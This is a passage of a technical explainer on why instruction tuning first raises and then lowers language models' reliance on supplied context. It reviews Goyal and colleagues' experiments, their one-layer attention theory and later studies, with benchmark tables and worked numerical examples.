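They tracked general progress with the average score on four standard benchmarks: GSM8K for school mathematics, MMLU for general knowledge, SQuAD for reading a passage, and ARC-Challenge for reasoning about science questions. They left out GSM8K for the Alpaca runs because training on Alpaca doesn't improve scores on it, so those averages aren't comparable with the others.

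Goyal and colleagues also used the benchmarks to choose the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They tried two rates and kept whichever gave the higher benchmark average. Developers often choose settings this way, but it means the results describe models tuned to do well on benchmarks. A rate chosen for context reliance might have produced a different curve.

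### Llama2-7B on TULU

The paper gives the most detail for Llama2-7B trained on TULU. The scores below are counterfactual accuracies.

| Test | Before tuning | Peak | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over conflict datasets | 30% | 60% | about 35% |
| CF_World_Facts (invented events) | 40% | almost 90% | gradual decline |
| CF_Quotes (altered sayings) | 40% | 70% | decline |

CF_Bio, the set of altered biographies, followed the same pattern. It presumably started well below the other two sets, since both began above the overall average.

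These changes are too large to be explained by chance in the selection of test questions. With 400 questions, as in CF_World_Facts, it would normally shift a score by two or three percentage points, but the score rose by almost 50.

The benchmark average rose throughout training and, as Goyal and colleagues stress, kept rising long after reliance on the context had begun to drop. But it changed much less than the average on the conflict datasets, which rose by 30 points and then fell by 25. The benchmark axis on the plots for this run covers only about ten points. A developer who watched only the benchmarks would have seen slow, steady improvement and no reason to stop training early.

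### Where the curve ends

By the end, Llama2-7B had lost most of what it had gained, but its average was still about five points higher than before tuning. This small net gain fits the title of the conference paper, which says that instruction tuning "may not actually improve" context reliance. A workshop version has a stronger title, *Why Instruction Finetuning Can Worsen Context Reliance*, which holds for this run's average only in comparison with the peak.

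Even the small gain is uncertain, because the untuned model's score will be too low if it often rambles in the unfamiliar template. Suppose the untuned model gives a usable answer half the time, and 60% of those answers follow the passage. Its counterfactual accuracy is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If training quickly teaches it to answer every time and changes nothing else, the score doubles to 60%. If the share of answers that follow the passage later falls to 35%, the score falls to 35% too. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the measured averages without any increase in the model's preference for the passage.

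Parametric accuracy would help separate the two possibilities. Early in training, it would rise along with counterfactual accuracy if the model were only learning to answer, but fall if the model were relying more on the passage. Goyal and colleagues plot parametric accuracy but report no numbers for it in the text. They describe the later decline in context reliance as a shift towards answering from memory.

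The decline is harder to explain by formatting. A model that follows the passage on 60% of items has clearly learned to answer in the template, and further training on the same template shouldn't undo that. Longer answers wouldn't lower the score either, because the context's answer counts wherever it appears in the output.

### Other models and datasets

The paper plots seven of the nine possible pairings of its three models and three datasets, leaving out Pythia on UltraChat and Mistral on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues report the same rise and fall in context reliance across all their settings, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one odd training run or a peculiarity of TULU.

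The evidence is weaker for some pairings of model and dataset than for others. When Pythia trained on TULU, its benchmark average stayed between roughly 31% and 35%, judging by the scale of the plots, so reliance fell with little benchmark improvement. The plots for Pythia on Alpaca have training steps on the horizontal axis instead of benchmark scores, so they show reliance rising and falling but not whether the benchmarks were improving at the time. The labels also indicate that two of that run's three conflict tests were multiple-choice, a format that shows the model both answers.

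### Explanations that Goyal and colleagues rejected

Overfitting to repeated examples, where a model memorises them and does worse on new material, can't have caused Llama2-7B's decline on CF_Quotes. The model's score peaked well before the end of the first epoch, so the decline began before it had seen any example twice. Goyal and colleagues also note on their project website that the decrease begins quite early in training. The model could still have been adapting too closely to the general character of the data, for instance to how often a correct response required the context.

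Forgetting was another possible explanation for the decline in context reliance. Fine-tuning a model for one skill often damages its other skills, and the damage normally grows as training continues. Goyal and colleagues argue that their result looks different, because context reliance improved before it fell, and scores on standard benchmarks kept rising.

The benchmarks show that the model wasn't getting worse in general. The shape of the curve is weaker evidence, because two overlapping processes could produce it. The model might quickly learn to respond to requests while slowly losing its habit of following a passage, and the combined effect would rise and then fall, as in the invented example above. Goyal and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they changed the training examples to see whether the decline went away.

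The rise and fall might also have been a side effect of the training method. To save computing power, most of the runs used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The rank, a setting that determines how many weights are added, was 128. Goyal and colleagues therefore repeated the run of Llama2-7B on TULU with full fine-tuning, which updates all of the model's weights, and again saw reliance rise and fall. The changes on CF_Quotes seem to have been smaller, since the plotted accuracies lie roughly between 40% and 60%, compared with 30% to 70% under LoRA. LoRA may therefore affect how much reliance rises and falls, but the pattern also occurs without it.

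Context reliance dropped in much the same way when the prompt told the model to use only the context. Goyal and colleagues added the instruction "Answer the question based on the input context only" to check whether instruction tuning was making the model better at guessing when a user wants the real capital of Afghanistan, in which case an improvement would be scored as a failure. They tested Llama2-7B with and without the instruction throughout its training on TULU. Other wordings, including one that introduced the task as reading comprehension, gave similar results.

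This check is probably the most important one for anyone who uses such a model to read documents. The decline on CF_Quotes supports the same conclusion, because its items make it completely clear what the user wants.

The last explanation was that the model was learning or relearning facts that the test contradicts. Alpaca might contain examples that name Paris as the capital of France, and training on them would make the model more likely to answer "Paris" even when a passage names Lyon. Goyal and colleagues found that 5% of Alpaca's examples contained the names of countries or their capitals. When they removed these examples and trained Llama2-7B on the rest, its counterfactual accuracy on CF_Capitals still rose and then fell.

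So the model became more inclined to answer from memory, even about facts that the instruction data no longer mentioned. Goyal and colleagues see this as a broad shift in how the model answers, but the experiment doesn't show what caused it. The remaining 95% of Alpaca still had plenty of requests to answer from memory, such as the one about primary colours, which could encourage a general habit of recall. Removing every example without a context didn't prevent the decline either, so the researchers turned to the examples with one.

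### Larger and newer models

All three models date from 2023, and none has much more than seven billion parameters. The experiment doesn't show whether a model ten times larger would follow the same curve. It also used only supervised training, not the preference training or reinforcement learning that usually follows. Those stages could restore reliance on the context or reduce it further.

The paper includes two examples from commercial models of 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini answered "Kahlo" when the supplied article gave "Klimt", and GPT-4o answered "thymine" when the article gave "guanine", although both were instructed to rely on the article. These cases show that larger models with much more training could make the same kind of mistake, but not how often it happened or whether either model had been more faithful earlier in its training.

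As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a direct repeat of the 50-step measurements on newer models. Pandere et al. and Du et al. tested newer models on false context, but compared only the base and instruct versions. For Llama2-7B on TULU, that comparison would have shown a gain of about five points but not the peak. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested OLMo-2-7B stage by stage, but their tests involved no knowledge conflict.

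Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein (2026), in *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, come closest to a replication, though they were studying a different question. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta model with about one billion weights, on the instruction and preference data that the Allen Institute for AI used for its OLMo-2-1B. Their tests included 1,064 conflict items from Goyal and colleagues and 8,067 from Xie and colleagues. They report no rise and fall on either set, and the model gave the context's answer around 80% to 90% of the time throughout instruction tuning and DPO.

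They could have missed an early peak because they saved the model only every 1,000 steps during instruction tuning. Each step covered 128 examples, so the first 1,000 steps covered 128,000. That is more than two passes through Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples. Goyal and colleagues saw peaks well before the end of one pass.

The wide spacing of the tests doesn't explain why the later scores were so high, though. If Llama-3.2-1B had behaved like Llama2-7B, its accuracy should have been low or falling by then. Wangsajaya and colleagues introduced each question as reading comprehension, but that alone is unlikely to explain the scores, because nearly the same wording had made little difference for Llama2-7B. Model size may matter more, since a one-billion-weight model probably stores fewer of the facts that the passages contradict, or stores them less firmly. The instruction data was also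 different. Their result is a reason to doubt that every model loses most of its early gain, but it is little evidence about newer models of seven billion weights or more.

Their main finding is that instruction tuning can change which passages a model follows. For each item, they measured features such as the length of the passage and how many words it shared with the question, then calculated how well each feature separated the items on which the model gave the context's answer from those on which it didn't. During instruction tuning, Llama-3.2-1B came to favour passages that were shorter, more fluent and closer in wording to the question, but its overall accuracy did not improve. They saw the same tendencies when they compared the released versions of OLMo-2-1B, OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B from before and after instruction tuning. The kind of document a model follows can therefore change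 while its average accuracy stays steady, and after tuning a model might follow a long or awkwardly written contract less reliably.

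## Why reliance falls: the training examples and their gradients

Examples without a context, which make up about 70% of Alpaca, can't be the whole cause of the decline. When Goyal and colleagues trained Llama2-7B only on the examples with a context, its accuracy on CF_World_Facts still rose and then fell.

Accuracy on CF_Capitals also rose at first and then dropped during fine-tuning on SQuAD, even though SQuAD seems very well suited to teaching a model to read. Every example in it has a passage that contains the answer word for word.

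Goyal and colleagues found that a different filter worked. They measured how easily a model could predict each response with the context deleted, then removed the 25% of examples with the most predictable responses. They describe this as a quarter of Alpaca, but presumably mean a quarter of the examples with a context, since the others have no context to delete. When a model was trained on the remaining examples, its context reliance barely dropped from its early peak, and with the same filter on SQuAD, it didn't drop at all.

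Goyal and colleagues conclude that the predictable examples are the main cause of the decline. The smaller amount of data probably doesn't explain the result, because cutting Alpaca by 70% had not prevented the drop. Slower progress in general probably doesn't explain it either. Benchmark scores were lower after the 25% filter than with the full data, but they were also lower in the run on context-only examples, where reliance still fell.

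The paper doesn't report a run that removed a random 25%, which would have strengthened the evidence. Predictable responses may also differ from the rest in length or type of task, in which case the filter would have changed the mix of those too. Later work has nevertheless adopted the explanation. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025), for instance, cites it as a reason to add knowledge-conflict examples to the training data.

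### Context-critical and non-context-critical examples

Goyal and colleagues call a training example context-critical if the model needs the context to produce the whole response. An example is non-context-critical if the model could largely predict the response without the context. They measure this with perplexity, which is calculated from the loss on the response:

perplexity = exp(loss / number of tokens in the response)

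For a one-token answer, perplexity is one divided by the probability of the correct token. We assumed earlier that a model without the context gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 for the question about Messi's country and 0.01 for the price of the Hawaii trip, so the perplexities are about 1.1 and 100. The Messi example is therefore non-context-critical and the Hawaii example is context-critical.

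The two types of example differ by degree. The filter removed a fixed 25% of examples, and many of the remaining responses were presumably still partly predictable without the context. The classification also depends on the model. A model that learned more facts in pretraining can predict more responses without the context, so more of the same dataset will be non-context-critical for it. This might make larger models more prone to the decline, but the filtering experiments didn't test that.

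A response can be predictable even if the model could not predict the answer in advance. During instruction tuning, the model predicts each token of the response given the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher forcing. Goyal and colleagues give the example of a request for the five top goalscorers from a given country, where the context is only the country's name. The model needs the context to predict the first player. The first player's name then reveals the country, so the model can predict the other four names from memory.

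Suppose each name is one token. Without the context, the model gives the first name a probability of 0.02 and each of the others 0.6. The losses are 3.91 for the first name and 0.51 for each of the rest, which gives a perplexity of about 3.3. If the request instead asks for the five best players according to a table of scores, the earlier names don't help the model much in predicting the later ones. If the model gives each name a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 20. Both responses have five names, but only the first name in the first response requires the context.

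*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) describes the same problem in a task where a model has to find a path through a graph. Many edges leave the starting point, so the first step is hard to predict. For each later step, teacher forcing supplies the previous point, and the model only has to find the edge that continues from it. The paper calls this shortcut a "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic by reading its questioner's body language. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the shortcut, because the later steps are easy in the new examples too.

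### A model with one layer

The filtering experiments don't explain why predictable examples do no visible harm at first. To explain this, Goyal and colleagues analyse a transformer with one layer and one attention head, which is simple enough for them to calculate the effect of each training step.

Each input consists of a context, a subject and a relation, such as [Bangkok, Thailand, capital]. When a training example has a context, the correct answer is always the context token, here "Bangkok". The analysis assumes that the relation initially receives no attention, so the model divides its attention between the context and the subject. If p is the share that goes to the context, the model scores the possible answers as follows:

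scores = p × v(context) + (1 − p) × v(subject)

Here v(context) and v(subject) are the scores that the context and subject tokens contribute to each possible answer. They depend on the value weights, which also hold the model's parametric knowledge. If the model learned in pretraining that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand, v(subject) gives "Bangkok" a high score even without the context. The value of p depends instead on the query and key weights, and it starts at one half.

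In a context-critical example, the model initially scores every possible answer equally from the subject alone, so only the context favours the correct one. In a non-context-critical example, the model has already learned the fact. The proofs assume that it starts out better at recalling such facts than at reading them from the context, with the subject alone giving the correct answer more than twice the probability that the context alone would.

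Each example pushes p up or down during training. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the strength of this pull towards the context is proportional to:

p(1 − p) × (1 − P) × [context's score for the correct answer − subject's score for it]

P is the probability the model currently assigns to the correct answer. The term in square brackets sets the gradient's direction and is positive for context-critical examples and negative for non-context-critical ones, where attention to the subject gives a higher score. The factor (1 − P) shrinks the gradient as the model gets better at the example.

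**Proposition 1** concerns a dataset with at least as many context-critical examples as non-context-critical ones. Only the query and key weights can change. Let G(t) be the total push towards context tokens after t updates. In the paper's notation, G(t) = θ_Cᵀ[−∇L(W⁽ᵗ⁾)]φ(r), where θ_C is a component that all context tokens share, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and φ(r) represents the relation. For some learning rate:

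G(0) > 0 and G(1) < 0

The first update therefore increases attention to the context and reduces attention to the subject, and the second does the reverse. Because all context tokens share a component, training on Bangkok also changes the model's attention to Lyon. This fits the finding that reliance on passages about capitals fell even after the researchers had removed all examples that named countries or capitals.

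**Proposition 2** adds an example without a context, such as [Thailand, capital], whose answer the model already knows. If G_S is the push towards subject tokens and G_C the push towards context tokens, then at the start of training:

G_S(with the new example) > G_S(without it), while G_C stays the same

Pure-recall examples therefore strengthen the pull towards the subject, but according to Proposition 1 the reversal can happen without them. This matches the experiment in which reliance on the context fell during training on Alpaca's context-only examples.

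**Proposition 3** lets the value weights change as well. Let q(t) be the probability that the subject alone would give the correct answer to a context-critical example after t updates. Then:

q(1) − q(0) > 0

As the model continues to memorise the answer, it depends less on the context to predict the response, so the example becomes less context-critical.

**Theorem 1** applies these results to a context that conflicts with a memorised fact. If M(t) is the normalised share for the context's answer after t updates, then under the conditions of Proposition 1:

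M(1) > M(0) and M(1) > M(2)

Reliance on the context rises after the first update and falls after the second. The theorem covers only these two updates, but the declines measured in Llama2-7B took hundreds of updates.

### The reversal in numbers

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how the pull can change direction. Suppose the correct answer to a context-critical example has a score of 2p, all of it from the context. For a non-context-critical example, the score is 2p + 6(1 − p), because memory contributes up to 6. The training data contains equal numbers of each, and the loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−score)).

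The pull on p is the rate at which the loss falls as p rises. A small increase in p raises the context-critical score by twice as much and lowers the non-context-critical score by four times as much. The pulls are therefore 2/(1 + e^score) and −4/(1 + e^score), respectively. The example leaves out the factor p(1 − p), which would scale both pulls equally and not change the direction of their sum.

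| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Context-critical score | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Context-critical pull | +0.54 | +0.28 |
| Non-context-critical score | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Non-context-critical pull | −0.07 | −0.33 |
| Sum of the pulls | +0.47 | −0.05 |

At p = 0.5, the model already does well on the non-context-critical examples, so the context-critical examples, which have a higher loss, dominate the update and raise p. At p = 0.9, the context-critical loss is lower, but the model pays too little attention to the subject to make full use of its memory. This raises the loss on the non-context-critical examples, and their gradients bring p back down.

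This reversal explains why predictable examples can do little harm early in training and more later, but it isn't enough to explain a decline. If training starts at p = 0.5 and takes small steps, p rises towards about 0.87, where the two pulls cancel, and stays there. It never reaches 0.9, where the total pull would be negative.

### Overshooting the balance

A large first step can carry p past the balance point. In this example, a learning rate large enough to raise p from 0.50 to 0.95 in one update lowers it to 0.82 in the next. Proposition 1 describes this pattern, which holds for "some learning rate" but not all.

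The proof depends on a similar effect. Goyal and colleagues let the learning rate grow without limit, so that the first update moves nearly all attention to the context. The shift is slightly larger in the context-critical examples, so their factor p(1 − p) is closer to zero and they have almost no influence on the second update. With more training examples, the difference in attention between the two types gets smaller, and the learning rate required for the proof grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples. A lower rate might also produce the reversal, as it does in the example above, but the proof doesn't establish how low it could be.

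Overshooting is a poor match for the measured decline, which was long and gradual. With the same learning rate, the next update raises p from 0.82 to 0.90, and later updates bring it closer and closer to the balance point of 0.87. The model swings around that point rather than continuing to lose reliance.

### Memorising the context-critical answers

A longer decline is possible if the balance point moves, and Proposition 3 gives a reason why it might. If the model partly memorises the answers to the context-critical examples, the subject now contributes up to 1 to the score. The score becomes 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so attention to the context makes less difference. At p = 0.87, the context-critical pull drops from 0.30 to 0.13, while the non-context-critical pull stays at −0.30. As a result, p declines even if the steps are small, and it settles at about 0.70.

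The effect is much larger when the context conflicts with what the model remembers. Suppose the context contributes 2p to the answer it supports, and memory contributes 6(1 − p) to the remembered answer.

| | p | Average training loss | Normalised share for the context's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.166 | 0.12 |
| Balance before memorising | 0.87 | 0.120 | 0.72 |
| Balance after memorising | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.40 |

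The context's share rises from 12% to 72% and then falls to 40%, while the training loss improves throughout. If the model memorised the context-critical answers so well that the subject contributed as much as the context, the pull from the context-critical examples would disappear and p would slowly drift towards zero.

A memorised answer reduces the loss on a context-critical example only when the model sees that example again. In the one-layer theory, every update uses the whole dataset, so the model sees each example at every step. But Llama2-7B's reliance on context began to fall on CF_Quotes during the first pass through the training data. Memorising individual answers can't explain this early part of the decline, except where the dataset contains near-duplicates.

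The model may instead learn patterns that carry over to new examples. After training on a few hundred requests to classify reviews, for instance, it will assign high probability to "positive" and "negative" as responses, so it can predict part of the response without using the review. This would lower the loss on later context-critical examples and weaken their gradients, much as memorising their answers would. Goyal and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

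Better reading could also reduce the context-critical loss, but it could either raise or lower p. If the context's contribution doubled to 4p in the context-critical examples alone, their pull at p = 0.87 would drop to 0.12 and p would fall. If it doubled in both types, the non-context-critical pull would also shrink, to −0.03, and p would rise. The direction therefore depends on which skills improve and in which examples, and we can't determine that for Llama2-7B from a one-layer model.

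Training only the query and key weights should prevent the memorising that Proposition 3 describes. When Goyal and colleagues tried this, reliance on the context was higher on some conflict datasets but not on others, so the result is at best partial support for the explanation.

### What attention shows

Goyal and colleagues also measured Llama2-7B's attention to the context while they trained it on Alpaca. They gave it passages from CF_World_Facts and averaged the attention over all layers. This average rose and then fell, as their theory would suggest.

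They describe this as an interesting correlation and don't claim that the change in attention caused the change in reliance. Lower attention to the passage doesn't always mean that the model uses it less. In a model with many layers, an early layer can copy information from the passage into the model's representation of the question, and a later layer can use that information while attending only to the question.

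An average over all layers can also hide the heads that matter. Pandere and colleagues suppressed five attention heads in each of three base models with three to four billion weights, choosing heads in the later layers that seemed to favour the context. The share of conflict prompts on which the model followed the context dropped by 31 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 83 in Gemma-3-4B. When they suppressed five random heads from the later layers instead, the average change was between zero and three points. Llama2-7B has 1,024 heads, so its average attention could rise or fall without much change in the few that decide between the context and memory.

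Training experiments give better evidence that changes to attention can alter reliance. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Every question came with eight documents, and they varied how many were from the question's field. Models trained with eight relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer, but they did worse without documents and were more easily misled by documents that supported a wrong answer, so they had come to rely more on the context.

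Uzunoglu and colleagues then trained some models with eight relevant documents but updated only part of the weights. Updating only the attention weights made the models rely more on the documents than updating only the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that researchers often associate with stored facts. This held for all three model sizes they tested. The attention curve in Llama2-7B does not come from this kind of intervention.

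They also compared the size of the gradients in the feed-forward layers and in attention. When the training data included relevant documents, the gradients shifted towards attention, and the shift was statistically significant in 19 of 20 comparisons with models trained on questions and answers alone. This supports the general claim that reliance depends on how useful the context is during training. It doesn't test the proposed reversal, because they averaged the gradients over the whole of training, so an early pull towards the context and a later pull away from it could cancel out.

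### Stronger memories and larger losses

If non-context-critical examples cause the decline, reliance on the context should fall most on questions where the model already favours an answer from memory. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, report this pattern for another kind of training, on-policy distillation. In this method, a small student model writes its own responses and learns to match a larger teacher model's probabilities for each next token.

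The student model, the base version of Qwen3-4B, answered questions about scientific papers. For the test, one fact in each paper was changed so that the paper supported a different answer. Training raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0% to 52.4% but lowered it on the edited papers from 44.5% to 39.2%. Of the questions it answered correctly from the original paper, the model kept the old answer after the edit on 20.1% before training and 35.8% after training.

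Xu and colleagues also divided the questions into four groups by how strongly the student had favoured the original answer without any document. The tendency to keep that answer increased by about 5 percentage points in the group with the weakest preference and by 20 points in the group with the strongest. They point out that when each training question comes with only one supporting document, a model that ignores the document can give the same answers as one that uses it. The training examples then do not distinguish the two models, and the Messi example has the same problem.

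Distillation differs from instruction tuning in ways that may matter here, since the student learns from its own responses and receives a set of probabilities for each token. Xu and colleagues also tried ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers, which is much closer to instruction tuning. Accuracy rose from 49.0% to 50.2% on the original papers and fell from 44.5% to 43.8% on the edited ones. The direction is the same as in distillation, but the fall of 0.7 points is small, and the comparison would miss any peak earlier in training.

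## What changing the training data does to reliance and to benchmark scores

If predictable examples cause the decline, training that favors using the context over recalling memorized facts should prevent it. Removing those examples kept reliance on the context high but lowered benchmark scores somewhat. But many instruction datasets don't store the context separately from the request, so developers can't easily delete the context to find which responses the model can predict without it. Goyal and colleagues therefore also tried adding examples that contradict the model's memory and limiting which weights the training could update.

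### Adding examples that contradict memory

Counterfactual augmentation adds knowledge conflicts to the training data, with the context's answer as the correct response. In the one-layer theory, if the input is [Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital] and the correct response is "Chiang Mai", attention to the subject, Thailand, favours the wrong answer, Bangkok. The loss starts high because the model has already learned the real capital, so training on the example strongly shifts the model towards using the context.

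Goyal and colleagues added Natural Questions passages with swapped names, made using Longpre and colleagues' method, to two instruction datasets. When the added passages equaled 10% of Alpaca's original size, accuracy improved notably on CF_Bio but not on CF_Quotes. When they equaled 1% of TULU's size, the gain on CF_Bio was minimal and reliance on the context continued to decline. The two runs differed in both instruction data and proportion, so they don't show how many conflict examples a developer would need.

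The CF_Bio result supports the theory, but CF_Bio, like the training data, consists of passages with swapped names, so the model had trained on something very close to the test. The CF_Quotes result suggests that what a real network learns from one kind of context carries over to another less fully than in the one-layer model, at least between passages and instructions to break a habit.

The augmentation also lowered SQuAD accuracy from 76% to 62% in the Alpaca run but did not change it significantly in the TULU run. The drop is surprising because SQuAD and the added examples both reward a model for taking the answer from the passage. Goyal and colleagues point out that SQuAD's passages agree with the facts, while the added examples discourage factually correct responses.

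A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could lower the score without making the model worse at reading the passage. Suppose the model finds the answer in the passage for 60% of the questions, and memory supplies the correct answer for 40% of the rest. Its SQuAD score is then 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 76%. If the new training cuts memory's contribution from 40% to 5%, the score falls to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 62%. In a knowledge conflict, memory supplies only wrong answers, so the same cut would not lower the score.

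The model might also learn to avoid whatever it remembers. The remembered answer is wrong in every added example, so giving it a lower probability reduces the loss even if the model doesn't use the passage. On SQuAD, this habit would make many correct answers less likely. The model might instead learn to pick the name that looks out of place, which would work on many swapped passages but not on real ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

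Including the original version of each swapped passage might reduce the damage. The model would then have to read the passage to answer both versions correctly, because the remembered answer would be right in only one. However, many of the originals would be predictable examples, so some of the gain in reliance might disappear.

### Training only the attention weights

In their other experiment, Goyal and colleagues updated only the query and key weights, which should limit how many new answers the model can memorise. Accuracy improved on CF_World_Facts but not on CF_Bio or CF_Quotes, and benchmark scores could be lower than with ordinary training. They attribute the lower scores to regularisation, meaning that the restriction makes the model less able to fit its training data.

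This is a weak test of the proposed cause, because the predictable examples were still in the training data.

Uzunoglu and colleagues report results for a similar restriction in three Qwen3 models. Compared with training only the feed-forward layers, training only the attention weights (presumably including the value weights) raised accuracy by 2 to 9 points when the test documents supported the correct answer and lowered it by 6 to 12 points when they supported a wrong one. Without documents, accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower, but the difference was statistically significant only for the largest model.

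### The same instructions with and without passages

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison. They took about 29,000 instruction examples from the training data of Self-RAG, a method that teaches models to retrieve passages as they write. They trained one version of each model on the examples with their supporting passages, and another on the same examples without the passages. In the version with passages, each passage came just before the sentence it supported, and the loss covered only the response.

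The table gives accuracy when the model receives a passage at test time. The conflict set is a version of Natural Questions whose passages contradict the usual answer. The last column gives average accuracy over 11 datasets, including the other two in the table.

| Base model | Training | Conflict set | SQuAD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Without passages | 54.1 | 42.9 | 52.9 |
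| | With passages | 75.1 | 58.3 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Without passages | 60.7 | 64.9 | 57.7 |
| | With passages | 72.3 | 69.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Without passages | 58.2 | 62.7 | 60.2 |
| | With passages | 71.0 | 60.5 | 66.5 |

When Lee and colleagues trained models with passages, accuracy on the conflict set rose by 12 to 21 points. SQuAD scores rose for two of the three models, so greater reliance on the context doesn't have to cause the loss that Goyal and colleagues saw. One likely reason is that the passages were ordinary ones, which didn't train the models to avoid remembered answers.

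The change had little effect on general benchmark scores. On seven tests of common sense, science knowledge and language understanding, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.4 after training with passages and 68.2 after training without them. A developer who looked only at these averages would have no reason to prefer either model, even though their scores on conflicting passages differed by nearly 12 points.

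These results support the claim that examples without a context make a model rely more on memory. They don't show whether predictable examples with a context cause a decline in reliance on the context, because Lee and colleagues compared finished models after three epochs and did not track reliance during training. Lee and colleagues describe the earlier finding by Goyal and colleagues as coming from data without external knowledge. But Goyal and colleagues also saw reliance fall in models trained only on Alpaca's examples with a context, and in models trained on SQuAD. A model's reliance could likewise peak and then fall during training, yet still end well above that of a model never trained with passages.

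### What changes inside the model

Lee and colleagues also looked at which part of the text received the most attention as the model generated each token of an answer. The passage received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens when the model had been trained with passages, and for 23.6% when it had been trained without them. The model trained without passages attended most to its own earlier output for 51.1% of tokens.

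They then ran two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one trained with passages and one without, on the same questions with and without a passage. For each version, they compared the hidden states (the internal activations at each layer) from the two runs. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the two states point in the same direction, so the passage has had little effect on them. The average similarity was 0.83 for the model trained without passages and 0.55 for the one trained with them, where it dropped to about 0.3 in the early layers. The passage therefore changed the hidden states more in the model trained with passages, although such a change doesn't guarantee that the answer follows the passage.

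Another experiment changed only which tokens counted towards the loss. When Llama 3.1 8B was also trained to predict the passages, its accuracy on the conflict set fell from 72.3% to 47.0%, below the 60.7% it reached after training without passages. When the passages were in the request instead of the response, the same change lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 33.6%.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a model has to store the passages in its weights to predict them well, and so learns less about using them. Some of the decline may reflect a broader loss of reading skill, because accuracy on DROP also fell, from 44.0% to 30.3%, when the passages were in the response. Either way, adding passages to the training data isn't enough to make a model rely on them, because it also matters which tokens the model has to predict.

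### The cost when there is no context

Training with passages made models worse at answering questions when no passage was given. To find out why, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to write false answers and supporting passages, then trained some models on this data with the passages and others without them. The models trained with passages memorised fewer of the false answers and kept more of their original knowledge than those trained without. They also followed the context better at test time, whether it was true or false.

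This partly fits the proposed cause. A passage that supplies the answer reduces but doesn't remove the need to memorise it, so the model might still gradually learn to predict the response from memory.

Uzunoglu and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a standard benchmark that normally supplies no documents. The table gives Qwen3-14B's average accuracy over four subjects, scored against the true answer. In the last row, a lower score suggests that the documents misled the model more often.

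| Documents at test time | Before this tuning | Tuned on questions alone | Tuned with eight relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 64.1 | 58.4 |
| Supporting the correct answer | 85.4 | 86.6 | 89.8 |
| Supporting a wrong answer | 36.9 | 43.4 | 28.5 |

Tuning on questions alone raised the model's accuracy with misleading documents but hardly changed its accuracy without documents. This suggests that the model relied less on the documents rather than learned many more answers. Tuning with relevant documents lowered accuracy with misleading documents, and the ordinary benchmark score was 5.7 points lower than after tuning on questions alone. Both changes in accuracy with misleading documents appeared in all five model sizes.

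Before tuning, Qwen3-14B could answer 63.5% of the test questions without documents, so it could probably answer many of the similar training questions from memory too. Tuning with documents still increased its reliance on them. The one-layer theory allows for this because the documents raised accuracy to 85.4%, so they were usually a better source than memory. The result is also compatible with the decline in reliance during training on SQuAD if reliance peaks and then falls but stays above its starting level. Comparing models only before and after training can't reveal such a peak.

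### Mixing the data or using two models

Because each kind of training has a drawback, Lee and colleagues tried combining them. They kept the total number of examples fixed and varied the share that included passages (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%). A larger share generally improved answers when a passage was provided and slightly worsened them when it wasn't, and an even mix gave the best balance.

Using two models worked slightly better than using a single model trained on mixed data, with an average score of 56.7 compared with 55.6. Questions with a passage went to the model trained with passages, and all other questions to the model trained without them. Two sets of LoRA weights showed a similar trend, so a developer could keep one base model and switch between small sets of added weights.

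The 1.1-point advantage comes from nine datasets and excludes the conflict set, where a model needs the passage to give the altered answers. The rule also checks only whether there is a passage, not whether it is relevant or correct. When Lee and colleagues increased the number of retrieved documents to 20, the advantage of the model trained with passages narrowed, perhaps because irrelevant documents distracted it.

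Some of the benefit carried over to images. Lee and colleagues gave both versions the same further training on pictures and then had them describe images. On one test graded by a GPT-4 model, the version trained with text passages scored about 9 points higher on average. The gap grew to 18 points when the grader penalised invented details more heavily. Training a model to use supplied material can therefore help on tasks well beyond the training task, although adding conflict examples to Alpaca didn't help with altered quotations.

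### Conflict data for retrieval systems

Developers of retrieval systems may accept some loss of recall from memory, since their models normally have documents to work from. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* trains models on 13,500 questions from ConFiQA, a dataset of mostly passages that contradict what the model learned in training. The full method first splits the documents into single facts and keeps the most relevant ones. A small classifier then marks the facts that seem to conflict with the model's knowledge, and an extra term in the loss rewards attention to them.

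The results without the extra term come closest to ordinary fine-tuning on conflict data. The table gives the percentage of exact matches. FaithEval is a separate test in which the conflict lies in the passage's reasoning.

| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary loss | With the attention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ConFiQA, simple questions | 49.0 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
| | FaithEval | 53.1 | 50.9 | 64.4 |
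| | SQuAD | 46.0 | 40.2 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | ConFiQA, simple questions | 64.2 | 88.5 | 94.3 |
| | FaithEval | 23.8 | 54.2 | 61.6 |
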